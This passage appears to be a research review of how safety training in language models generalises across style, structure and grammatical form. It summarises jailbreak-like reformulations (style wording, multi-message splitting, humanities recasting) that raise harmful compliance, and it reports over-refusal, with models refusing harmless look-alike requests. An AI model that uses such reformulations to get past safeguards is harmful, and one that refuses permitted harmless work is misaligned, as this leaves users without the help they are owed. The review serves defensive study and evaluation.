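The researchers took harmful requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its core, using only words from the original. A second model compared the meaning of the two versions, and the researchers checked 100 examples by hand. They discarded the 4% of requests that GPT-4o could not shorten, which left 2,134 pairs. Then they gave both versions of each request to 36 models from seven families.

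Thirty-two of the 36 models complied more often when the style wording was present, and a paired statistical test gave p = 0.0002. Mistral models showed the largest increases, while Llama and Gemma models showed small increases or decreases. The same trend appeared when two other models replaced GPT-4o as the judge. Benchmarks therefore partly measure how their authors phrased the requests.

But the shortened versions may differ from the originals in more than style. With the bare phrase "healthy snacks", it is unclear whether the user wants a list, a definition or an opinion. A model given a bare harmful phrase might reply with general information that no judge would call harmful, which would make the original look more dangerous by comparison. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues added six standard styles to 50 hand-picked requests. Average compliance rose for every style, by between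 1.5 and 28.7 percentage points, but for one style it rose in only 16 of the 36 models. This experiment also used bare requests as its baseline, so it does not remove the problem.

To find out why some models were more affected than others, the researchers examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token as it processes a text. For each of the 35 models where they could do this, they subtracted the average attention to the core of the request from the average attention to the style wording. Models with a larger difference tended to show a larger increase in compliance. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.456 (p = 0.006).

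That correlation is moderate. Its square is about 0.21, so the two rankings share only about a fifth of their variance. It did not hold on two of the seven benchmarks, and researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour at all. A model could also attend to style wording because it is about to comply, in which case the attention would not be causing the compliance. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how much style affected it.

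Xiao and colleagues also checked how often word pairs from the style wording occurred in the OLMo models' public instruction data. The pairs occurred more often when the style wording had led the model to comply than when it still refused. Perhaps models learn from thousands of harmless examples to answer requests in a familiar style.

### Training on a style and testing on it

Xiao and colleagues tested this idea by controlling the training themselves. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training, and trained it further on 1,000 harmless instructions. In some runs all the instructions asked for a list, in others all asked for a poem, and in others the styles varied. They then tested each model on the 2,134 harmful requests, rewritten in each of the styles.

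Harmful compliance rose after every version of this training, as other researchers have found with harmless data. It rose most sharply when the style of the test matched the style of the training. Mixing in instructions without style wording greatly reduced the effect, and varied styles produced the smallest overall rise. Whether the style wording came at the beginning or end of the instruction made little difference. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of 36 models because every model faced the same harmful requests and only the training differed. Any loss of meaning in the shortened requests therefore could not produce this pattern.

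In a follow-up test, compliance also rose for harmful requests that asked for the trained style in different words. It rose considerably less for requests that began with the same words as the training instructions but did not ask for that style. The model seems to have associated compliance with a kind of task more than with particular wording.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few safety examples in the same style as the rest of the fine-tuning data. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 harmless instructions to write poems, its compliance with harmful requests for poems rose by 39 percentage points. Compliance rose by 17 points when the training data also included 50 ordinary safety examples, and fell by 1.5 points when it instead included 50 safety examples rewritten to ask for poems.

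The researchers compared SafeStyle with five other defences and with no defence, using three models, six styles and two public datasets. SafeStyle had the best average rank for safety and a middling rank for helpfulness. They measured helpfulness on ordinary instructions, which would not show whether models refused more harmless requests that look harmful. SafeStyle also had less of an advantage outside the trained style. After training on instructions to write legal documents, compliance averaged over six styles rose by 56 points with no defence, but fell by 0.9 points with ordinary safety examples and 1.5 points with SafeStyle.

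The model could probably still tell which of the 2,134 requests were harmful, since fifty examples could hardly have taught it that. The examples probably taught it to keep refusing harmful requests when someone asks for a poem.

### The same content in a different structure

Broomfield and colleagues sent models the same text in one message or over several, and the same content in one image or several. They tested eight models on the first comparison and six on the second, all from 2024 or earlier.

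On average, the models complied with 21.0% of requests made in a single message and 24.1% of those made in several. The gap was wider for images, at 16.4% for a single message and 28.4% for several. These rates are on the high side because any response that scored above zero for harmful engagement in any run counted as a failure.

The averages again leave out much of the inconsistency. Of the requests that Claude 3 Opus answered harmfully in at least one of the two message structures, 42% got a harmful answer only when spread over several messages and 8% only when sent in a single message. Unlike the other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash complied somewhat more often when the content was in one image than in several. A developer who fixed the structure that drew the most harmful answers from one model could therefore miss the worst structure for another.

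Broomfield and colleagues also built a safeguard that changes the input without changing the model. A model first rewrites the request as a plain English instruction without answering it, and the main model responds to the rewritten version. If it refuses, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the main model answers the original request, so answers to harmless requests aren't affected by anything lost in the rewriting.

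The researchers tested this on GPT-4o with the two kinds of input that had most often got past its safeguards. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. With NeMo Guardrails, a widely used tool from Nvidia, compliance fell to a similar 7%, but 42% of the harmless requests were refused. The rewriting requires extra computation for every request, and it can help only with forms that the rewriting model can read.

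Because GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the refusing, the result is evidence about understanding as well as defence. The model could work out what the unusual input was asking for, and it could recognise the request as one to refuse once the wording was plain. When the request arrived in the unusual form, it often did not combine these two abilities.

### The inference from StructTransform

*StructTransform* restated 159 harmful requests in eight forms and gave them to several models and defences. The average harmful compliance rate was 47.56%, and it was 93.46% when a request was counted if any one of its eight forms got a harmful response. The paper concludes that safety training relies mostly on token-level patterns and does not lead models to recognise harmful concepts.

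Three observations in the paper support this conclusion. Robustness to one form did not carry over to another, different forms seemed to get past refusals on different requests, and more capable models were often more vulnerable. A model that refused because it understood the harm should not show the first two patterns, and greater ability should help it understand the harm.

The combined rate of 93.46% does not show that each form exposes a different set of blind spots. A model that answered each version at random with probability 47.56% would answer at least one of the eight about 99% of the time (1 − 0.5244⁸). The 47.56% average is also not typical of unusual forms in general, because the researchers chose the eight from those that had performed best in earlier experiments.

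The third observation has a simpler explanation, which the paper mentions. Smaller models often could not understand the restated requests, so they could not answer them. The larger models understood them better, which exposed a weakness that the smaller ones may well have shared. As Wei and colleagues had argued, each new ability needs safeguards of its own.

The other studies confirm that robustness fails to transfer between forms, but literal token matching does not explain this well. Translation replaces nearly every token in a request, yet in Zhou and colleagues' test GPT-4o refused 89% of the requests in Chinese and 91% in English, though its developer may have included Chinese refusals in its training. *StructTransform* also reports that safety training generalised reasonably well to rewording within ordinary language. In Xiao and colleagues' follow-up, compliance rose for a familiar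 style even when the words asking for it were new.

A more plausible version of the claim is that refusals depend on broader features of form, such as grammar, style or the kind of task. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that models learn to associate sentence patterns with subject areas, and that this association sometimes overrides what a prompt means. A sentence pattern here is a sequence of parts of speech, which many different sentences can share. They used this association to get around refusals in both GPT-4o and a small open model.

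### Gaps in coverage

On the mismatch account, the models failed because their safety training had not covered those forms. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation most directly in *Mood Matters*. They took 100 harmful requests, all written as commands, rewrote them in seven other grammatical forms, and gave them to 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tried each request ten times and counted a single harmful answer as compliance. Compared with the commands, the form that raised compliance most did so by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model.

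The researchers then looked for a cause in three public datasets used to train chat models. They checked whether the last sentence of each user prompt was a command or a question. It was a command in 59% to 87% of prompts, depending on the dataset and the stage of training. Such data contains far fewer refusals of harmful requests in other grammatical forms.

To find out whether this imbalance mattered, they fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model that had only been pretrained. About 1% of the training examples concerned safety. When all the safety examples were commands, the model refused every harmful command but complied with 85% of harmful requests in the grammatical form it refused least often. When the safety examples came in varied grammatical forms, compliance in that form fell to 8%. Scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed.

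Along with the improvement, compliance with harmful commands rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers suspect this happened because the mix contained fewer safety examples phrased as commands, while most of the ordinary training data still consisted of commands to obey. So the model's refusals in each grammatical form depended partly on how many safety examples it had seen in that form, and it had not learned a single rule about harm that it could apply to all of them.

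Gaps in training coverage explain these failures well, but they do not fully answer the critics, because a person who knows why a request is dangerous does not need separate lessons for commands and questions. If a model needs examples in every form, that is a sign that its refusals depend on form. Tests on forms absent from the varied training data would be more informative, because good results would suggest that the model had learned something more general.

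### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may also recognise harm in an unfamiliar form and still not refuse. Klerings and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful commands and found that they were about as accurate on the other grammatical forms as on commands. Their accuracy was modest, at around 70%, when guessing would give 50%. The rewriting safeguard gives similar behavioural evidence, since GPT-4o refused requests it had answered in another form once it had restated them plainly.

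If this is what usually happens, then *StructTransform* is right that refusals fail to track harm, but wrong to conclude from this that the model has no concept of harm. A small number of examples might then be enough to restore the refusals, as the 50 in SafeStyle seem to have been.

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a model recognised the harm in a request. GPT-4o may have recognised the harm only after the rewriting made it obvious. A model that performs a complicated conversion may also treat the request as a technical exercise and never evaluate its purpose.

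### Errors by the judge

Some apparent failures may be scoring errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels and found that the judges became less reliable when the prompts or models differed from those used to validate them. This happens when a test puts requests in unusual forms. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety departed from their prior assumptions. Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge will apply even a careful definition of harm.

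Errors in a paired test matter most when they are more common in one form than in the other. The comparison remains fair if a judge misses a tenth of the harmful answers in both forms, but if it misses them mainly in one form, the test can show a difference where none exists.

WildGuard, the judge Klerings and colleagues used, has a known weakness of this sort. *When Refusal Looks Safe* reports that adding a stock refusal to the start of the harmful responses in a test set changed WildGuard's verdict to "harmless" for 38% of them. Adding unrelated sentences did so for fewer than 1%. When Klerings and colleagues labelled 120 responses themselves, their labels matched WildGuard's on 91.7%. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled the response a refusal and the human labelled it compliance. Its errors therefore probably made the models look safer than they were. They could also have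 exaggerated the effect of grammar if models more often began a harmful answer with an apology when the request was a command. But nothing in the study suggests a difference large enough to account for gaps of up to 71 points.

Judge error alone is unlikely to explain the effect. Zhou and colleagues validated their judge in each language and still found the effect, and Xiao and colleagues found it with three different judges. Judge error could account for much more of the effect's size in studies with less careful scoring. *StructTransform* relies heavily on language models for evaluation and acknowledges that this leaves a margin of error.

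### Results on models from 2026

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, some of which are now several generations old. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recast harmful requests from a standard industry benchmark as exercises in the style of the humanities. Across 31 models, compliance was 3.84% for the original requests and about 55% for the recast ones.

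Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 9.2% of the recast requests, GPT-5.4 with 30.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 73.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash with 81.0%. Compliance rose for every developer's models, by 14 percentage points for Anthropic's and by more for everyone else's. Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusals still depend too much on familiar wording, and that giving models a deep understanding of the duty to avoid harm remains an unsolved problem.

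These figures are far higher than Zhou and colleagues', although the models are newer. The main reason is probably that the recast requests change more than their form. They conceal the harmful goal and give the model another task, so its training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Broomfield and colleagues exclude tests of this second kind from their definition because such tests can greatly change what a request means. A model that complies may have failed to detect the harmful goal, or detected it and still prioritized the task.

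The scoring probably raised the figures too. Three models voted on each response. They were given the response without the request and told to count doubtful cases as unsafe. The highest rate for any category, 69%, was for advice about elections. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit harms such as violence, so their verdicts on election advice may also be less reliable. But compliance with recast requests about violent crime was also high, at 60%, and the original requests, scored the same way, had a rate of 3.84%. Lenient or strict judging seems unlikely to produce a difference that large by itself.

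Newer models still have the problem, at least when a change of form also hides the purpose of the request. But the most resistant model complied about one-ninth as often as the least resistant, which is evidence against the idea that safety fine-tuning must always fail in this way. It is less clear what the most resistant models have learned, because the benchmark reports no results for harmless requests recast in the same style. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low compliance rate could reflect an ability to recognize the hidden purpose or a tendency to refuse strange requests of any kind.

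## Testing whether harmless look-alikes are answered

A model that refuses every request that sounds alarming will do very well on a harm benchmark, because the requests in such benchmarks tend to sound alarming. The same model would refuse to explain how to kill weeds, but the benchmark would not measure that error. Testers therefore also need harmless look-alikes, on which the word rule and the harm rule disagree. These test the second requirement for understanding, that a judgement should change with the meaning even when the wording barely changes.

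### Building a look-alike test

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a question can resemble a harmful request. Some questions use a word with an innocent second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), a violent figure of speech, or a violent verb with a harmless target such as weeds. Some concern violence in a video game or a sport. Others ask for a definition, a historical fact, or private-sounding details about a public figure or a fictional character. The rest combine discrimination with nonsense, such as asking why white grapes should not have children.

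The researchers then wrote 200 harmful questions by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". The two sets therefore share many alarming words, and a model that relied on those words would do badly on one set or the other.

Writing prompts by hand limits the size of a test. OR-Bench and PHTest are larger, with 1,319 and 3,269 look-alikes, because their makers generated the prompts automatically and used models to check them, as Lu and colleagues explain. Li and colleagues, who generated look-alikes for training, found that prompts made this way are less reliable.

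### Scoring partial refusals

Models sometimes refuse a request and then answer it anyway, so Röttger and colleagues sorted responses into three groups. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, even a wrong one. Full refusal includes responses that only offer an alternative, such as suggesting that the user decorate a piñata instead of smashing it. Partial refusal is any mixture of refusal and compliance, as when Llama 2 declined to promote illegal activities and then suggested ways to kill time at an airport.

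Two people labelled each response, and they agreed at least 93.8% of the time for every model. Automated scoring ranked the models in the same order but missed most of the partial refusals. GPT-4 labelled 5.6% of Llama 2's responses to harmless prompts as partial refusals, while people labelled 21.6% that way. A filter that searched for stock phrases counted one of GPT-4's answers as a refusal because it began with condolences about a dead hamster.

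The table gives the human labels for three models. The researchers tested two of them with and without a safety-focused system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request).

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Harmful: full refusal | Harmful: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, safety prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
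| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, no prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

### Reading the two error rates together

On the harmful prompts alone, Llama 2 with its safety prompt was the best model in the table. On the harmless prompts alone, the best was Mistral without a prompt, which also gave detailed instructions for violent assault. A simple way to combine the two halves is Youden's J, a statistic for any yes-or-no test:

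J = (share of harmful prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused)

A model that refuses everything gets J = 1 − 1 = 0. A model that answers everything also gets 0, and one that refuses at random gets 0 on average. Only a model that treats the two kinds of prompt differently can score above zero.

The result depends on how the tester counts partial refusals. If only full refusals count as refusals, Llama 2 without a prompt scores 0.84 and Mistral with a safety prompt scores 0.78. If partial refusals count too, Llama 2 falls to 0.70 and Mistral stays at 0.78, so the ranking reverses. It may be fairest to treat a partial refusal as a mistake on either kind of prompt, since it is unhelpful when the question is harmless and unsafe when it is harmful. The two models then score almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.69.

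J also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. If partial refusals count as refusals, Llama 2 with its safety prompt scores 0.40 and Mistral without one scores 0.34, although Llama 2 refused most of the harmless prompts and Mistral answered most of the harmful ones. A developer needs to see both error rates because the two mistakes have different consequences. Röttger and colleagues think it reasonable for many products to tolerate some over-refusal in exchange for much better safety.

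XSTest attributes the over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to particular words. Llama 2 was ten times the size of the Mistral model and generally more capable, yet it refused far more harmless prompts, which suggests that the cause was its safety training and not a lack of ability. Its responses also show that it often understood the harmless meaning. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe context, such as a video game, but mostly recognised that context in its refusals. It partly refused 68% of the questions with figures of speech, typically by rejecting the literal meaning and then answering the intended one. In these cases the model had worked out what the user meant, but that did not determine whether it refused.

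Röttger and colleagues say that XSTest has only "negative predictive power", because failing it exposes a particular weakness, but a good score may not generalise. The prompts are short English questions, and they have been public since 2023, so a newer model may have trained on them.

### Stock refusal sentences as a cause

Röttger and colleagues could not check what had made Llama 2 so sensitive to words, because its developer had not published the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* reports experiments in which the researchers controlled the training. They took four pretrained models that had not been trained as assistants and trained each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe answers.

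The safety examples came from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, in which 1,922 of 2,163 answers open with a refusal and then give a rationale. A larger model rewrote the 256 answers so that the researchers could vary the refusal sentence and the rationale separately while keeping the requests the same. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmless look-alikes (XSTest and OKTest) and harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) after each version of the training.

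| Content of the safety answers | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale only, in generic terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

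Removing the refusal sentence nearly doubled the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered, and naming the requested act raised it further. Moving the sentence from the beginning of the answer to the end raised compliance from 39% to 60%. The other three models also answered far more look-alikes when trained on rationales alone.

These results fit the paper's explanation that a model learns to associate a stock sentence with the wording harmful requests share. A rationale such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" begins differently for each request, so the model has to use more of what the request says.

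The models' uncertainty about their first token fits this explanation. The researchers measured it with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token and H is 0 when the model is certain. On harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B had an average entropy of 1.11 after training on rationales alone, about the uncertainty of an even choice among three tokens (e^1.11 ≈ 3). When training also included the refusal sentence, the average was 0.04. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the average was 0.84 without the refusal sentence and 0.25 with it, so the sentence also made the model more certain of its first token on prompts it should have answered.

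The most informative experiment replaced the refusal sentence with "Thank you for asking!" This opening is not a refusal, but compliance on XSTest still fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with a real refusal sentence. Repetition alone therefore caused most of the drop seen with refusal sentences. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%, still well below the result for rationales alone.

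The researchers also tried to tie over-refusal to single words. They chose five words, such as "shoot" and "money", and marked one at a time by adding the refusal sentence only to answers whose requests contained it. They then tested 50 harmless prompts for each word. Marking "shoot" lowered compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts from 88% to 72%, while marking any other word left it at 88% or higher. The result for "money" is less convincing, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was marked but also fell to 42% when any of the other four words was. Only six points of the drop, or three prompts, were specific to the word.

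The models trained on rationales more likely got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than merely became less cautious, at least for the requests in these tests. Nearly all the models refused almost every plain harmful request, so a modest loss of caution might hardly show there, and the small rise on MaliciousInstruct is what one would expect from such a loss. A loss of caution should show more clearly on harder tests, which include disguised requests. But on four of these, Llama-3.1-8B complied with about as many harmful requests after training on rationales alone (20% on average) as after training on both parts (21%). Mistral's averages were 15% and 16%.

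Scoring may also explain part of the rise on MaliciousInstruct. When GPT-5.1 judged the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance was 2% with rationales alone and 0% with both rationales and the refusal sentence. But in one run with twice as many safety examples, Mistral complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct when trained on rationales alone, compared with 3% when its training answers also had the refusal sentence. A developer who drops the refusal sentence should still test whether the model complies with harmful requests.

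The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and very little data, but the result also held with larger models and more data. Llama-3.1-70B answered 50% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on both parts and 75% after training on rationales alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 42% and 79%. With 2,048 safety examples instead of 256, Llama-3.1-8B still answered 70% after training on rationales alone. Adding more short refusals made the shortcut worse. When the model trained on refusal sentences alone, its compliance fell from 48% with 256 examples to 16% with 2,048.

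Length doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made the answers about as long as a bare refusal, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of the harmless prompts.

Scoring is a more serious limitation. On harmless prompts, the judge counted a response as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer, even when a useful answer followed. A model that had learned to apologize before answering would lose points, so some of the gap may reflect answers with disclaimers rather than actual refusals. This strict judge agreed well with human labels, but the researchers checked this only on responses from a model trained on rationales alone. That model's compliance on XSTest was 71% under the strict rule and 81% under a more lenient one. The lenient figure for the model trained on both parts would show how much of the gap remains.

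The training was also much simpler than a commercial developer's, with a single round of SFT and no look-alikes in the data. Meta's released chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the same harmless prompts and complied with 7% of AdvBench prompts, so rewriting the refusals is not the only way to reduce over-refusal. The experiment does show that two training sets with the same requests can teach different rules. It supports the narrow criticism of SFT and offers an easy partial remedy within SFT.

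### Separating look-alikes before teaching refusals

Lu and colleagues changed how the model processes requests without changing the refusals. A model trained to refuse one request tends to refuse others that it processes similarly, so their method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement, adds a short stage before ordinary SFT that makes the model process harmless look-alikes less like harmful requests.

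This stage uses the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones from Anthropic's transcripts, without any answers. The researchers take the model's activations for each prompt at a middle layer and compare prompts by cosine similarity, s, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each prompt, training lowers the quantity

log(1 + Σₚ exp[16(0.75 − s)²] × Σₙ exp[16(s − 0.25)²])

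The first sum runs over prompts from the same group and the second over prompts from the other group. A squared term is set to zero when a same-group pair has a similarity above 0.75, or when a mixed pair, with one prompt from each group, has a similarity below 0.25. A mixed pair with similarity 0.35 adds exp(0.16), or about 1.2, to the second sum, while one with similarity 0.85 adds exp(5.76), or about 317. Training therefore concentrates on the look-alikes that the model confuses most with harmful requests.

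The later layers stay frozen during this stage, and a small additional loss term for ordinary text prediction helps preserve the model's other abilities. The stage takes less than a minute of computing time. SFT then trains the model on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals.

After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the look-alikes in OR-Bench, which neither model had trained on, and Llama-3-8B answered 85%. When the researchers instead added the same XSTest prompts to the SFT data, the two models answered only 53% and 59%. The share of harmful requests they handled safely fell by only one or two percentage points. The smallest model also improved, but the paper gives both 83% and 93% for what appears to be the same run. Compliance on XSTest itself rose to between 93% and 98%, but this is weak evidence because the models had trained on those prompts.

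All the look-alikes were XSTest questions and all the harmful prompts came from transcripts, so the two groups differed in style as well as harm. If the method had taught the models only to tell these styles apart, they should also answer harmful questions written in XSTest's style. But during the later SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B became more likely to refuse XSTest's harmful questions, while its probability of refusing the harmless ones stayed steady. This is strong evidence that this model wasn't relying on style alone.

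Other abilities declined somewhat. Llama-3-8B's score on a test of elementary science fell from 45% to 39%, and an automated judge preferred its answers to those of the model trained with SFT alone in 46% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Running the contrastive stage longer made the smallest model's answers considerably worse.

After the contrastive stage, the model separated harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes more clearly than it had after ordinary SFT, and the improvement carried over to look-alikes from other sources. But people had labelled every prompt as harmful or harmless, and all the look-alike benchmarks rely on alarming language or topics, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of hard cases.

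### Over-refusal in current models

Anthropic reports over-refusal in its system cards, the documents it publishes when it releases a model. In 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives over-refusal rates of 0.06% for that model, 0.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6.

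Mythos Preview had the fewest needless refusals of the three models, but it was also too permissive in one area. Its harmless response rate on rule-breaking requests was 97.84%, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. This is what one would expect if Mythos Preview refused less partly because it was less cautious, and not only because it was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

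Later cards report similar results. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, it places that model's rate among the lowest of any recent model. The improvement varies by type of work. In tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

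Rates well below 1% are much lower than Llama 2's 38%, but they were measured on different prompts, and the choice of prompts can greatly change the result. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the same version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 87% of the look-alikes in OKTest and 34% of those in OR-Bench. Anthropic also changes its tests between models. It added the controlled-substances category for Mythos Preview, so small differences between cards may reflect the test more than the model.

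Refusals can also come from classifiers that run separately from the model. Anthropic uses them alongside its strongest models to block dangerous uses. In September 2026, it said that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless or borderline requests "out of an abundance of caution", but that they make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the classifiers affected outside tests of Fable 5. On about 8% of the tasks in one index of economically useful work, the system fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, mostly for science questions. Another tester reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

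Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same network with different safeguards, so their scores can be compared directly. paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The lost points therefore don't measure what the network learned from safety fine-tuning. A tester who wants to measure that has to turn off the safeguard classifiers or count their interventions separately.

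## Looking inside the model for a concept of harm

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process may have mistaken the request for a harmful one, or it may have recognised the request as harmless and refused anyway, as Llama 2 seems to have done with many XSTest questions. Researchers can't tell which from the refusal alone, so they examine the network's internal state while it processes the request. They also test the third requirement for understanding this way, that an internal representation of harm should drive the refusal.

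### Activations, directions and probes

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers, and each one produces 3,584 numbers per token. A token's activations depend on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's activations can contain information about the whole prompt.

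A simple way to look for harm in the activations is to average them over a set of harmful prompts, average them over a set of harmless prompts, and subtract. For a chosen layer and token position, this gives the direction

r = (1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ h(zⱼ)

where h(xᵢ) stands for the activations on the i-th of n harmful prompts and h(zⱼ) for those on the j-th of m harmless ones. Suppose that a layer had only two numbers per token, and that the averages were (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (2, 0), because the two sets differ only in the first number. A new prompt at (2.8, 5) is close to the harmful average along this direction. Its second number, which might reflect the topic, makes no difference.

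The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the harmful prompts were mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, r would partly point from questions to commands.

Researchers test what a direction does by steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. If the model's answer changes in the expected way, the direction has a causal effect on the answer. A strong push can produce activations that never occur naturally, and the model may then write nonsense.

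A probe learns its own direction from labelled examples. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses a common kind, which gives a prompt or a series of actions the probability

s = σ(u · h + c)

of being unsafe. Training chooses the weights u and the constant c, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In that study, probes detected risks in the behaviour of AI agents more reliably than the outputs of guard models, which are separate models trained to classify harmful content. Unlike steering, a probe can't show that the model uses the information it finds.

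### Separating harm from refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depended on a single direction in each of the 13 open chat models they studied. Other researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harm. Researchers can't test this assumption with ordinary prompts, because a chat model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so a direction calculated from those prompts could represent either the harm in the request or the coming refusal.

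Zhao and colleagues therefore added the model's mistakes to the analysis. They collected undisguised harmful requests that a model answered and undisguised harmless requests that it refused. For each request, they recorded the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which also contains a few fixed tokens that chat software adds after the instruction. The model has access to the user's complete request at both positions.

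The researchers found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for answered harmless ones. Then they checked which centre the mistakes were closer to:

| Type of mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
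| Harmless request that the model refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations at the last token of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model then responded. At the end of the whole prompt, they clustered by how it responded. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens and found the clustering by harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction.

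This suggests a model can classify a request correctly and still give the wrong kind of response. But the grouping doesn't prove it, since the harmful requests the model answered may also have been phrased like the ones it refused.

### The test that separates the two directions

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction by taking the difference between the two centres at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, so the two were nearly perpendicular. The angle between them reveals little about what either direction does, however. A simple steering experiment also failed to distinguish them, because shifting the model's activations for a harmless request along either one made it refuse.

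The researchers used a task in which judging a request harmful and starting to refuse would lead to different words. The prompt stated what the user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No".

Pushing the cake request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model were now treating the cake as dangerous. Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This fits the idea that the refusal direction merely makes words of refusal, such as "No", more likely.

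When asked whether a harmful request was harmful, the model normally answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No". Adding the refusal direction also produced "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model more certain that the request was harmful.

The harmfulness direction made the model answer "Certainly" in this task, but outside it the same direction made the model refuse harmless requests. A change in the model's representation of how harmful the request is would explain both results, whereas a general push toward agreement would explain only the "Certainly" answers.

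What the refusal direction represents is less clear. A reader of the researchers' online summary pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, and that a direction for declining should have made the model decline to answer. The researchers replied that they had named the direction for its effect. In their view, it mostly triggers the words models learn to use when refusing, and a model may have no higher-level concept of declining. They expected that a steered model not told to answer "Certainly" or "No" would sometimes decline and sometimes still say something like "No".

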